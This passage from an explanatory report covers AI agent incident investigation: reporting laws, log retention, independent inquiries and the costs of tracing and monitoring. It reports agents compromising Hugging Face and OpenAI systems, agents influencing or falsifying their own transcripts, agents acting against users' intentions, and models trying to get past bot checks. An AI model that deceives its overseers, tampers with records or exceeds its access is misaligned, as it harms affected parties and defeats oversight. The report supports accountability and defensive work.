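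| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | Large frontier developer, to the state | 72 hours |

New York's deadline is shorter, but the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under California's law, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. But that clause excludes tests designed to elicit such deception, and it requires evidence of a materially higher risk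 of catastrophe. In the EU, the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI could argue that this covers its internal research model.

These deadlines all start when a company learns of an incident or determines that one has happened, so they do not limit the time before that, such as the nine days OpenAI took to connect its agents to the attack.

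### Deletion rights and the duty to keep evidence

Traces often contain personal data. The Harlow trace includes Ortiz's name and request, and the invoice may name someone at the supplier. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation should keep personal data no longer than it needs to, and people have a right to have their data erased. That right has exceptions, including data that the organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim.

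A provider or deployer of a high-risk system can cite the AI Act's six-month minimum as a reason to keep logs. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls this a baseline for retention schedules, although Article 26 lets data protection law override it. The payments firm can't rely on that minimum and needs another reason to keep its records, such as accounting rules or its claim against whoever forged the invoice. The possibility of a future incident is a weak reason to keep every prompt for years. The firm's case is stronger if it has written down which records it needs, for what kind of investigation and for how long.

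Some customers sign a *zero-retention* contract, under which the model provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs after responding. This protects users if someone breaks into the provider's systems, but it removes the independent copy that could confirm the customer's log. A firm with such a contract needs to keep its own contexts, since the provider will have nothing to search after an incident.

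### The order in New York Times v. OpenAI

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The newspaper wanted to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and it worried that users were deleting the conversations that would show this. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

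The order covered ChatGPT's free and personal paid plans and most business customers of OpenAI's API. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to people uninvolved in the lawsuit, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June. After the parties reached an agreement, OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already set aside.

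The second dispute was over access. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case, but Stein upheld this order too, in January 2026.

Both sides had a reasonable concern. Without a hold, evidence would have kept disappearing, and nobody could have said afterwards what it contained. But the order preserved the private conversations of a huge number of people to study how one product behaved. A random sample, preserved from the start with names removed, would have been enough to estimate how often ChatGPT copied articles, though not to investigate a case like Harlow's, which requires one particular conversation. A court or regulator should therefore first ask whether it needs to estimate a rate or investigate a specific event, because the answer determines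 how much data a company has to keep.

The case also shows that a provider's stated retention period is only a default. In 2025, OpenAI's published policy was to keep API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and to remove deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. Anthropic's retention period for consumers that year was 30 days, or five years for users who let the company train on their conversations. If its systems flagged a conversation for breaking its rules, Anthropic could keep the text for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. Providers revise these terms often, so a firm should record the current ones whenever it signs or renews a contract.

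Firms also misjudge what logs they have kept. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, the incident responder Brandy Wityak describes clients who take three days to discover that they can't find a log or never stored it. Her cases involve employees who use AI tools without approval. Firewall logs of connections to AI services are usually the first to be lost, and they are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company and when. A firm can test its retention by trying to retrieve the complete trace of a task from five months ago.

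### Keeping less without losing the evidence

*Redaction* removes personal details before storage, but crude redaction can also remove evidence. If the payments firm replaced every bank account number with "[ACCOUNT]", investigators could no longer tell from the trace that the number in the payment came from the invoice.

The firm can instead replace each number with a code calculated from the number and a secret key:

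code = HMAC(key, account number)

HMAC is a standard way to combine a secret key with a hash. The same account always gets the same code, so an investigator can match the invoice to the payment and see that Harlow's earlier invoices had a different code. An ordinary hash would give less protection, because someone could hash every plausible account number and look for a match. Software can reliably replace account numbers because they have a fixed format, but it is less reliable at replacing a remark about somebody's illness in an email.

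*Encryption under separate keys* keeps the full text but limits who can read it. The firm encrypts each task's content with a different key and stores the keys in another system. Staff who run the assistant can see timings and error codes but not messages. The firm could require both the security team and the privacy officer to approve opening a trace, and could record each opening.

Separate keys also ease a conflict between deletion rights and tamper-evident logs. Deleting a record breaks a hash chain, but if the chain covers only the encrypted text, the firm can destroy the key instead and leave the chain intact. The content becomes unreadable, while the log still shows that a record existed. This works only if the firm destroys every copy of the key, including those in backups. It's also clumsy when one trace concerns several people, since erasing it for one person erases it for everyone.

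A third approach is to keep content briefly unless an alert extends the period, as Anthropic does with flagged conversations. The firm might delete ordinary contexts after 30 days but keep all of a task's records for two years if a monitor flags the task or a customer complains. The weakness is that the firm can lose the records of a problem the monitor misses. The forged Harlow invoice looked like an ordinary bill, so it might raise no alert, and the firm might learn of the fraud only when the real Harlow complains about non-payment two months later, after the contexts have been deleted.

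For the payments assistant, it makes sense to keep different records for different periods. The firm could keep full contexts for 30 days, and longer if they are linked to an alert. It could keep tool arguments, approvals, build identifiers and coded account numbers, which contain much less private text, for a year or more. For tasks that move money, it should keep the encrypted context for as long as a supplier might reasonably take to complain.

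### What a customer can ask of a model provider

A customer has few automatic rights after an incident. If the provider handles personal data on the customer's behalf, the GDPR requires the provider to tell the customer about a breach of that data without undue delay and to help the customer meet its own duties. But someone could poison a model so that it favours a fraudulent product without breaching any personal data, and The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) notes that existing notification laws give little guidance on such cases.

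The Legal 500 also warns that a vendor's contract may not mention forensic cooperation. It recommends checking that contracts cover model integrity, compromised suppliers and each side's duty to help when an incident affects shared systems. The gaps in evidence described so far suggest that contracts should include more specific terms.

| Term to negotiate | What it gives the firm |
|---|---|
| A hold on named requests within hours of notice | Stops automatic deletion during the investigation |
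| A written statement of which build answered each request | Identifies the model and settings behind the version name |
| Storage of retired builds for a fixed period, with replay on request | Allows tests on the original system after an update |
| Monitor scores and alerts for the firm's account | Shows whether the provider had a warning |
| Permission to share results with insurers, regulators and outside experts | Lets someone else check the findings |

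A small firm is unlikely to get all of these from a large provider. The hold and the build statement are the most realistic to ask for because they take little work and reveal few trade secrets. The hold is useful only if the firm gives notice before the provider's normal deletion date. If Harlow complains after 60 days and the provider keeps requests for 30 days, the provider will already have deleted them.

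Wityak has seen cases in which a company had documented that it needed a control but had never installed it, and this affected both the regulator's decision and the company's insurance cover. She advises companies to keep documenting, but to add the reason for any delay, the temporary safeguards and a review date.

### The dispute over independent inquiry

In July 2026, before its staff went to OpenAI, METR called for independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of serious agent incidents. It had already documented 44 cases, across four developers, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR thinks such an investigation needs, but the August inquiry provided only part of that access.

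| Access METR recommends | What the August investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the activity |
| Complete transcripts or working environments | About 1,300 transcripts, almost all from the main week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
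| Retraining without suspect data, for the most thorough inquiries | None |

METR wants this access so that investigators can explain why a model misbehaved. They would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, what else the agents would have done given the chance, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner.

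Critics of the August inquiry say that OpenAI kept too much control over it. The company could redact the report, and it limited the team to seven questions and a short period, although agents had compromised OpenAI's systems both before and after that period. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were also out of scope. Some critics argue that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill for their next invitation can't be fully independent, even if honest, and that the company gains a reputation for openness at little risk.

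Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent". They took no payment apart from the computing credits, and OpenAI twice extended their access. Their report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. This is useful because readers can know that something significant was deleted without learning what it was. OpenAI also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some of them.

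The published findings, which include falsified transcripts and a motive different from the one OpenAI gave, are some evidence that OpenAI's control did not make the report ineffective. But they can't show what the team would have found on the days and questions it wasn't allowed to examine. The critics are right that the inquiry can't support a verdict on OpenAI's wider conduct. Still, as the investigators say, the public knows far more about the attack than it would have from OpenAI alone. A voluntary inquiry like this one becomes a poor precedent if other companies treat its limits as the standard.

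### What aviation does differently

Critics often point to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as a better model. The NTSB takes control of the wreckage and can compel companies to hand over records. The airline and the manufacturer send experts to help, but the NTSB writes the conclusions and publishes much of the evidence. Under international rules, these investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not assign blame. US law supports this by keeping the NTSB's report out of lawsuits for damages. It also restricts publication of cockpit recordings to protect the crew.

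The flight recorder is the best-known part of the system. It's standard equipment, it survives a crash, and investigators know in advance what it contains, but it keeps recordings for a limited time. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737, and the crew landed safely. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and because nobody switched it off in time, it recorded over the event. Congress responded later that year by requiring 25-hour recorders.

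An AI company could adopt much of this, including an agreed list of fields to record and a duty to stop deleting records after an incident. But AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, and better logging wouldn't give outsiders the power to demand the logs. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to cooperate with the authorities but leaves the investigation to the provider.

The comparison also fails on several technical points. A flight data recorder stores a fixed set of measurements from one aircraft, while the evidence from an agent incident may consist of millions of words from hundreds of agents, including the private messages of people who had no part in it. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to influence their own transcripts, which an aircraft doesn't do with its recorder. A provider can also replace a model overnight, whereas wreckage stays where it fell until investigators arrive.

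With access to the build, investigators can rerun an AI agent many times from the same point, changing one fact at a time, which air accident investigators can't do with a crash. A legal right to have the developer preserve the build and run such tests could therefore be more useful than a right to read the logs.

### Working from public traces

Some investigators have no access to the company. Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, looks for signs of AI agents on the public internet. Much of its evidence comes from urlquery.net, a security service that opens any web address a visitor submits and publishes the result. An agent can use such a service to reach a site indirectly, which leaves a public record that the agent doesn't control.

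Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists five reports from September and October 2026, three of them on its volunteer blog. The first describes early agent activity and attempted hacking that the investigators found on urlquery.net. The second concerns agents that appear to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government websites.

A report of 4 October traces two attempts to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for AI models, by analysing a recording of the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. One attempt spread its code across 42 web addresses. Another report describes searches of five archives for historical newspapers, which may be a new kind of task for agents. Transluce lists the model and operator as unknown in both cases.

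The records can establish which address somebody requested and when. The content may reveal the purpose, since few people would split code into 42 addresses by hand to answer an exam question. But it can't identify who ran the agent, who could have been a developer training a model, a customer testing one, or a hobbyist experimenting at home. A writing style or naming habit that resembles a known model's is weak evidence, because models learn from each other's output and anyone can imitate a style.

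Transluce was able to name models in a report on public benchmark runs. It found that versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok had tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency or get past checks meant to block bots, but it did not establish that any of them got past a check. Even a confirmed model name doesn't show who is responsible, because anyone can download and run a model with public weights.

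Public traces also can't show how common such behaviour is. They cover only agents that happened to use a service that publishes its records, and an agent with ordinary internet access doesn't need such a service. The traces are valuable mainly because the agent's operator didn't choose what to release. Transluce can publish an address and a time, and a developer that has kept its agents' tool calls can search them for a match. A match lets the developer identify the run, the build and the instructions, but a developer that has already deleted the records can't rule out that the agent was its own.

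## What instrumentation costs

A developer that keeps a record of every tool call its agents make can check them against a public trace, but it has to pay to store them. Recording and monitoring also use computing power and can slow an agent down. Engineers have to build and maintain the recorders, staff have to review alerts, and investigators have to analyse the records after an incident. Researchers have often measured the computing overhead, but hardly ever the time people spend on this work.

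### Text is cheap to store, but activations are not

A token of English text takes about 4 bytes, so a run of a million tokens takes about 4 MB. The model's activations for the same run take far more. Suppose the model has 80 layers, and the hidden state at each layer contains 8,192 numbers of 16 bits (2 bytes) each:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes per token

The activations take up about 1.3 MB per token, or 1.3 TB for the run, roughly 330,000 times as much as the text. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, storing the text costs a hundredth of a cent a month and storing the activations costs $33.

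Copying activations off the chip could also delay the model's answers. A server generating 1,000 tokens a second would produce 1.3 GB of activations a second, which a modern link between chip and host can carry. But a server processing a long prompt at 50,000 tokens a second would produce about 65 GB a second, enough to fill a typical 64 GB-a-second link.

A firm that needs only one layer can store 16 KB per token, or 16 GB for the run. If it needs only a probe's results, it can store one score per token, which takes about as much space as the text.

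*Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) reports the sizes of real traces from XPerf, a tool that records agents' work and replays it to test model servers. Its developers ran eight agent applications on a server with two Nvidia H100 NVL processors, mostly using gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights. The traces averaged 4.6 MB per request, and the largest was 27.46 MB. A service that handled 10,000 such requests a day would accumulate about 17 TB in a year, and storing that much would cost about $420 a month at the assumed price. XPerf doesn't yet capture the arguments of tool calls, so a trace with everything an investigator needs could be larger.

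### Storing each piece of context once

Many harnesses send the whole conversation to the model at every call, and a recorder that logs each context in full stores the same text repeatedly. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, and each adds 1,000 tokens. The first context has 1,000 tokens and the last has 100,000, so the log contains:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens

A full log of the model calls contains 5.05 million tokens, but only 100,000 of them are new. The rest repeat earlier text. At 4 bytes per token, the full log takes 20.2 MB, while storing each piece of text once takes 0.4 MB. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the size of the full log but only doubles the storage needed if each piece is stored once.

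The harness can avoid this waste by storing each new piece of text under its hash. The record of each call then lists the hashes of the pieces in its context, in order. The 100 lists contain 5,050 hashes, which add about 0.16 MB at 32 bytes each. The lists can be shorter if each one refers to the previous context and adds only the hashes of new pieces, as c2 referred to c1 in the Harlow trace. The harness should also record a hash of each complete context, so that an investigator can check a context rebuilt from its pieces.

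Storing each piece of context once and referring to it afterwards saves space only when the pieces stay the same. DeerFlow, one of the research agents in the XPerf tests, puts a timestamp at the start of its system prompt, so the prompt differs at every call. A recorder that treats the prompt as one piece would save all of it again each time, so it should store the timestamp separately. Losing a shared piece also damages every context that refers to it. And if tasks share pieces, a firm can't fully erase one task by destroying its encryption key. Sharing pieces only within a task is simpler and still removes most of the repetition.

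### Recomputing activations later

Activations depend on the tokens and the weights, so a firm that keeps both can recompute the activations for the few runs that matter. A model of the size in the example has about 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 GB at 16 bits each. That is as much storage as the activations for 107,000 tokens, but the firm needs only one copy of the weights for all runs.

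A common approximation is two operations per parameter for each token, so recomputing a million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Gond and colleagues measured up to 527 trillion operations a second for matrix multiplication on an H100. At that rate, the recomputation would take about four and a half minutes on one H100, and longer for long contexts.

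Recomputation is impossible if nobody kept the weights, or if the provider has them and won't cooperate. It also fails if the record omits part of the input, such as an image. The firm should store the token numbers as well as the text, because the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way.

Even with complete records, the recomputed values may differ slightly from the originals because recomputation may add numbers in a different order. The server generated its answer one token at a time (decoding), while recomputation normally processes the finished text in a single pass (prefill).

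Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, measured how often the two processes agree. They generated answers on one Nvidia H200 processor, had a separate copy of the server read the same tokens, and compared the model's scores for every possible next token at each of 384 positions. Ordinary vLLM produced identical scores at 53 positions for Llama3.1-8B and at five for Gemma3-4B. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, all 384 positions matched for Llama, but only five or 192 matched for Gemma, depending on the server's attention software. Vosti, the server they designed to solve this problem, produced identical scores at every position. They don't claim that results will match across different hardware, compilers or number formats.

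The test counts any difference, however small. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found that probes tolerate rounding differences. But recomputed activations can't prove which of two nearly tied tokens the original server would have chosen. The risk is greater for mixture-of-experts models, where *CoRun* suggests that a tiny difference can send a token to another expert and so change the computation.

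An investigator can reproduce the original run more closely by making the server regenerate the recorded answer one token at a time and replacing each token it produces with the recorded one. XPerf already does this for performance tests, with no measurable slowdown. The method removes the difference between decoding and prefill, but the batch may still differ from the original one.

### Tracing and operating-system capture

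Tracing adds almost nothing to the time an agent takes. In the XPerf tests, OpenTelemetry's tracing software increased the time per request by 0.1 per cent. The program that collected the traces used under 5 per cent of a processor core and 2 GB of memory. It wrote 80 KB a second to disk, and logging the token numbers added 250 KB a second.

Tests of ordinary Java programs help explain why the delay is so small. *Evaluating the Overhead of the Performance Profiler Cloudprofiler With MooBench* (2024) found that recording one function call took about 2.3 microseconds with Cloudprofiler's buffered settings, and 5.5 or 7.1 microseconds with Kieker, another tracing tool. At 7.1 microseconds each, 100 spans would add less than a millisecond to a task whose model calls take seconds or minutes. *The Kieker Observability Framework Version 2* (2025), written by Kieker's developers, cites studies in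 which OpenTelemetry had significantly higher overhead than Kieker, but even ten times the overhead would hardly delay an agent.

Operating-system capture seems to add a little more overhead. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) timed Claude Code on three tasks on an Ubuntu Linux server, with and without their own recorder.

| Task | Without the recorder | With the recorder | Added time |
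|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The AgentSight evaluation ran each task only three times per condition. The agent relies on a remote model whose speed varies, so differences of a few seconds could be partly due to chance. The times also don't account for the second language model that AgentSight uses to interpret what it records.

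### Deterministic serving

Making a server repeat its answers exactly adds much more overhead than recording them. Published measurements of this overhead vary widely, partly because they use different models, hardware and workloads. *EigenAI* (2026) reports the lowest figure, a 1.8 per cent increase in delay for a deterministic server on Nvidia's Hopper processors, the family that includes the H100. That figure comes from the server's own developers, and tests of other systems have found far larger overheads.

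| Source and test | Ordinary server | Deterministic server |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: time for one task on vLLM, as reported on OpenAI's developer forum | 26 s | 42 s |
| Gond and colleagues: median response time on SGLang at 12 requests a second, with Llama-3.1-8B on H100 PCIe processors | 2.15 s | 4.64 s |
| Gond and colleagues: total output on SGLang for batches of 4,096 requests, same model and hardware | 100% | 64–76% |
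| *CoRun*: time for one decoding step on vLLM with 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms |
| *EigenAI*: response time on Hopper processors | 100% | About 102% |

In tests with three large models, *CoRun* found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode reduced total output by up to 74 per cent. CoRun's padding method recovered much of the loss on busy servers, but it was slower than the batch-invariant mode when only one request was active and the server padded the batch to more than 64 places. The method would be a poor fit for a payments assistant that handles a few invoices an hour.

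The slowdown also depends on whether a server can run only selected requests deterministically. On SGLang, adding one deterministic request to ten ordinary ones forced the whole batch onto slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second, compared with 931 when all 11 requests were ordinary. Gond and colleagues designed a system to avoid this. When 2 per cent of requests needed deterministic answers, its median response time was 2.21 seconds, 3 per cent above the ordinary server's.

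But their prototype can't reuse cached work between turns of a conversation. Agents depend heavily on that cache, because each call repeats most of the previous context. In the XPerf tests, 91 per cent of one coding agent's input was already in the cache at low load. A firm should therefore measure the overhead on its own agent before making every payment request deterministic.

### Probes and language-model monitors

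Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how much computation monitors need. Its Constitutional Classifiers are models that check conversations for attempts to get dangerous information, for example about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model it protected.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute required by putting a probe in front of the classifier. Their table compares each design with the company's previous system rather than with the protected model.

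| Design | Computation relative to the previous system | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous system, with separate checks on inputs and outputs | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5% | 0.050% |

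The monitor therefore does not add 3.5 per cent to the cost of running Claude. If the previous system still added 23.7 per cent, the new one would add about 0.8 per cent. This estimate is rough because Anthropic changed both the classifiers and the protected model between the two papers.

Most of the saving comes from the probe. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. They tested the new system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without affecting users' answers, and the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of that traffic to the classifier.

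These figures come from a monitor for dangerous conversations and may not apply to one that checks an agent's work. In the earlier example, a monitor that rereads the whole transcript after each of 100 steps processes 5.05 million tokens, although caching can avoid much of the repeated computation. If the monitor also has to approve each action before the agent continues, every check delays the agent.

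### The telemetry service that took down ChatGPT

Instrumentation can also break the system it is meant to observe. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes how a new telemetry service caused an outage of more than four hours across all of the company's services on 11 December 2024.

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters of computers, which it manages with software called Kubernetes. In each cluster, a data plane does the work, such as running models, and a control plane administers the machines. Engineers added a service to measure the control planes in more detail, but its configuration made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane. Each request took more computing resources in larger clusters.

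Larger clusters also sent more requests, so the load would have grown roughly with the square of the number of machines. A cluster with 100 times as many machines would have faced about 10,000 times the load. A test on a staging cluster the day before had found no problem because the overload appeared only above a certain cluster size. Engineers had checked how much processor time and memory the service used, but not how much work it created for the control planes.

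Programs in a cluster find each other through DNS, a directory that depended on the control plane. Each machine kept copies of recent directory entries. These copies expired over about 20 minutes, and until then they hid the failure while the rollout continued.

| Time on 11 December (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 pm | The rollout to the clusters begins |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts reach engineers |
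| 3:16 pm | Customers start to notice problems, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:20 pm | The rollout reaches the last clusters |
| 3:40 pm | The effect on customers peaks |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 pm | All clusters have recovered |

Engineers knew the cause within minutes but couldn't remove the service without the control planes, which were overloaded. They eventually regained access by shrinking the clusters, blocking new requests to the control planes and adding control plane capacity.

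### Staged release and load limits

In a staged release, engineers install a change on a few machines, check the results and then extend it in steps. Each step has to last long enough for delayed faults to appear. OpenAI's whole rollout took 29 minutes, while the cached directory entries could hide a failure for up to 20 minutes.

An early stage should also include one of the largest clusters, since small ones may not show the problem. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) points out that a trial with real traffic can still miss faults that occur only under full load. Engineers can look for these by simulating full load before the final stage.

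Load limits restrict how much work a recorder can create for other systems. If 5,000 machines each send a request every ten seconds, the receiving service gets 500 requests a second. With a limit of 100 a second, each machine could report only every 50 seconds, but the service would keep running. Machines should also stagger their reports so that the requests don't all arrive at once.

When a trace collector reaches its limit, it has to delay or discard records. It should log how many records it discards and when. The firm also has to decide whether the agent should keep working while recording is down. A payments assistant should probably hold its payments until recording resumes, since a short delay does less harm than a payment without a record. It makes more sense for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours to keep working.

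After the outage, OpenAI said it would release infrastructure changes in stages and monitor the control planes as well as the services. It also planned to deliberately deploy bad changes to test whether its systems would detect them, and to give engineers emergency access to an overloaded control plane. A firm should similarly be able to switch off its recorders without relying on the system they observe.

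### Comparing recording policies

A firm can keep every trace, keep a random sample, or hold every trace briefly and keep only those from tasks that trigger an alert or complaint. The table compares these policies for 10,000 tasks a day, using the average XPerf trace size of 4.6 MB and assuming that storage costs $25 per terabyte a month and that 0.5 per cent of tasks trigger an alert or complaint.

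| Policy | Stored after a year | Monthly cost | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for a year | 16.8 TB | $420 | Anything older than a year |
| Keep a random 1 per cent for a year | 0.17 TB | $4 | 99 per cent of tasks, including most rare incidents |
| Keep everything for 30 days and flagged tasks for a year | 1.5 TB | $36 | Incidents that nobody flags within 30 days |

The price of storage is a weak reason for a firm of this size to sample its text records. Privacy is a better reason to keep less, because under the first policy the firm holds a year of customers' messages. A very large service may also need to reduce the load on its collectors.

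*The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) measured that load in an extreme case, using two test services that did almost nothing except pass requests along. They handled up to 71,000 requests a second without tracing. With Hindsight, a system that records every request but collects the data only after a trigger, they handled 70,400, or 0.9 per cent fewer. With a tail-sampling setup based on the tracing tool Jaeger, they handled 41,400. That setup also overloaded its collector, which dropped 94 per cent of the trace data.

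An agent makes far fewer requests and spends most of its time waiting for a model, so tracing would slow it down much less. But the result shows that a policy meant to keep the important traces can lose nearly all of them if the collector is too small.

Usually, the only realistic option is to keep activations for a short time. At 1,000 tokens a second, saving every layer takes 4.7 TB an hour, while saving one takes about 59 GB. A firm could keep the last hour of one layer's activations, copy the relevant part when an alert fires, and recompute the rest.

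### Costs that nobody has measured

Staff time can easily cost more than storage. Suppose a monitor flags 0.05 per cent of requests, the share that Anthropic's newest classifier refused, and staff review every flag. A million requests produce 500 flags. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 42 hours and cost $2,500 at an assumed $60 an hour. Storing a million average XPerf traces would cost $115 a month. Anthropic's system blocks requests automatically, so these are not its actual costs, but a firm should probably spend more effort on reducing false alerts than on saving disk space.

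Engineering costs are harder to estimate. The Vosti server's engine has about 14,000 lines of code, plus 65,000 lines of mathematical proof that it gives the same answer every time. AgentSight has about 9,000 lines. These counts don't show how many hours the work took or what maintenance will cost. Gond and colleagues argue that faster batch-invariant kernels would need extensive work for each model and type of hardware. They suggest this may be why operators use deterministic serving mostly for debugging.

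There is also little evidence on the cost of analysis. The $400,000 of computing credits for the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack comes to about $300 per transcript, excluding the researchers' time. That inquiry was unusually large, so the figure is a poor guide to what a firm would pay to investigate one bad payment.

No published figures seem to exist for the hours needed to instrument a production agent and keep its recorders working, or for the staff time spent on real alerts. Providers haven't published what it would cost to preserve retired builds and rerun them for customers. No public study appears to compare the cost of investigating similar AI incidents with and without good records. Without such a study, a firm can calculate much of what it spends on recording but can only guess how much the records will save it after an incident.
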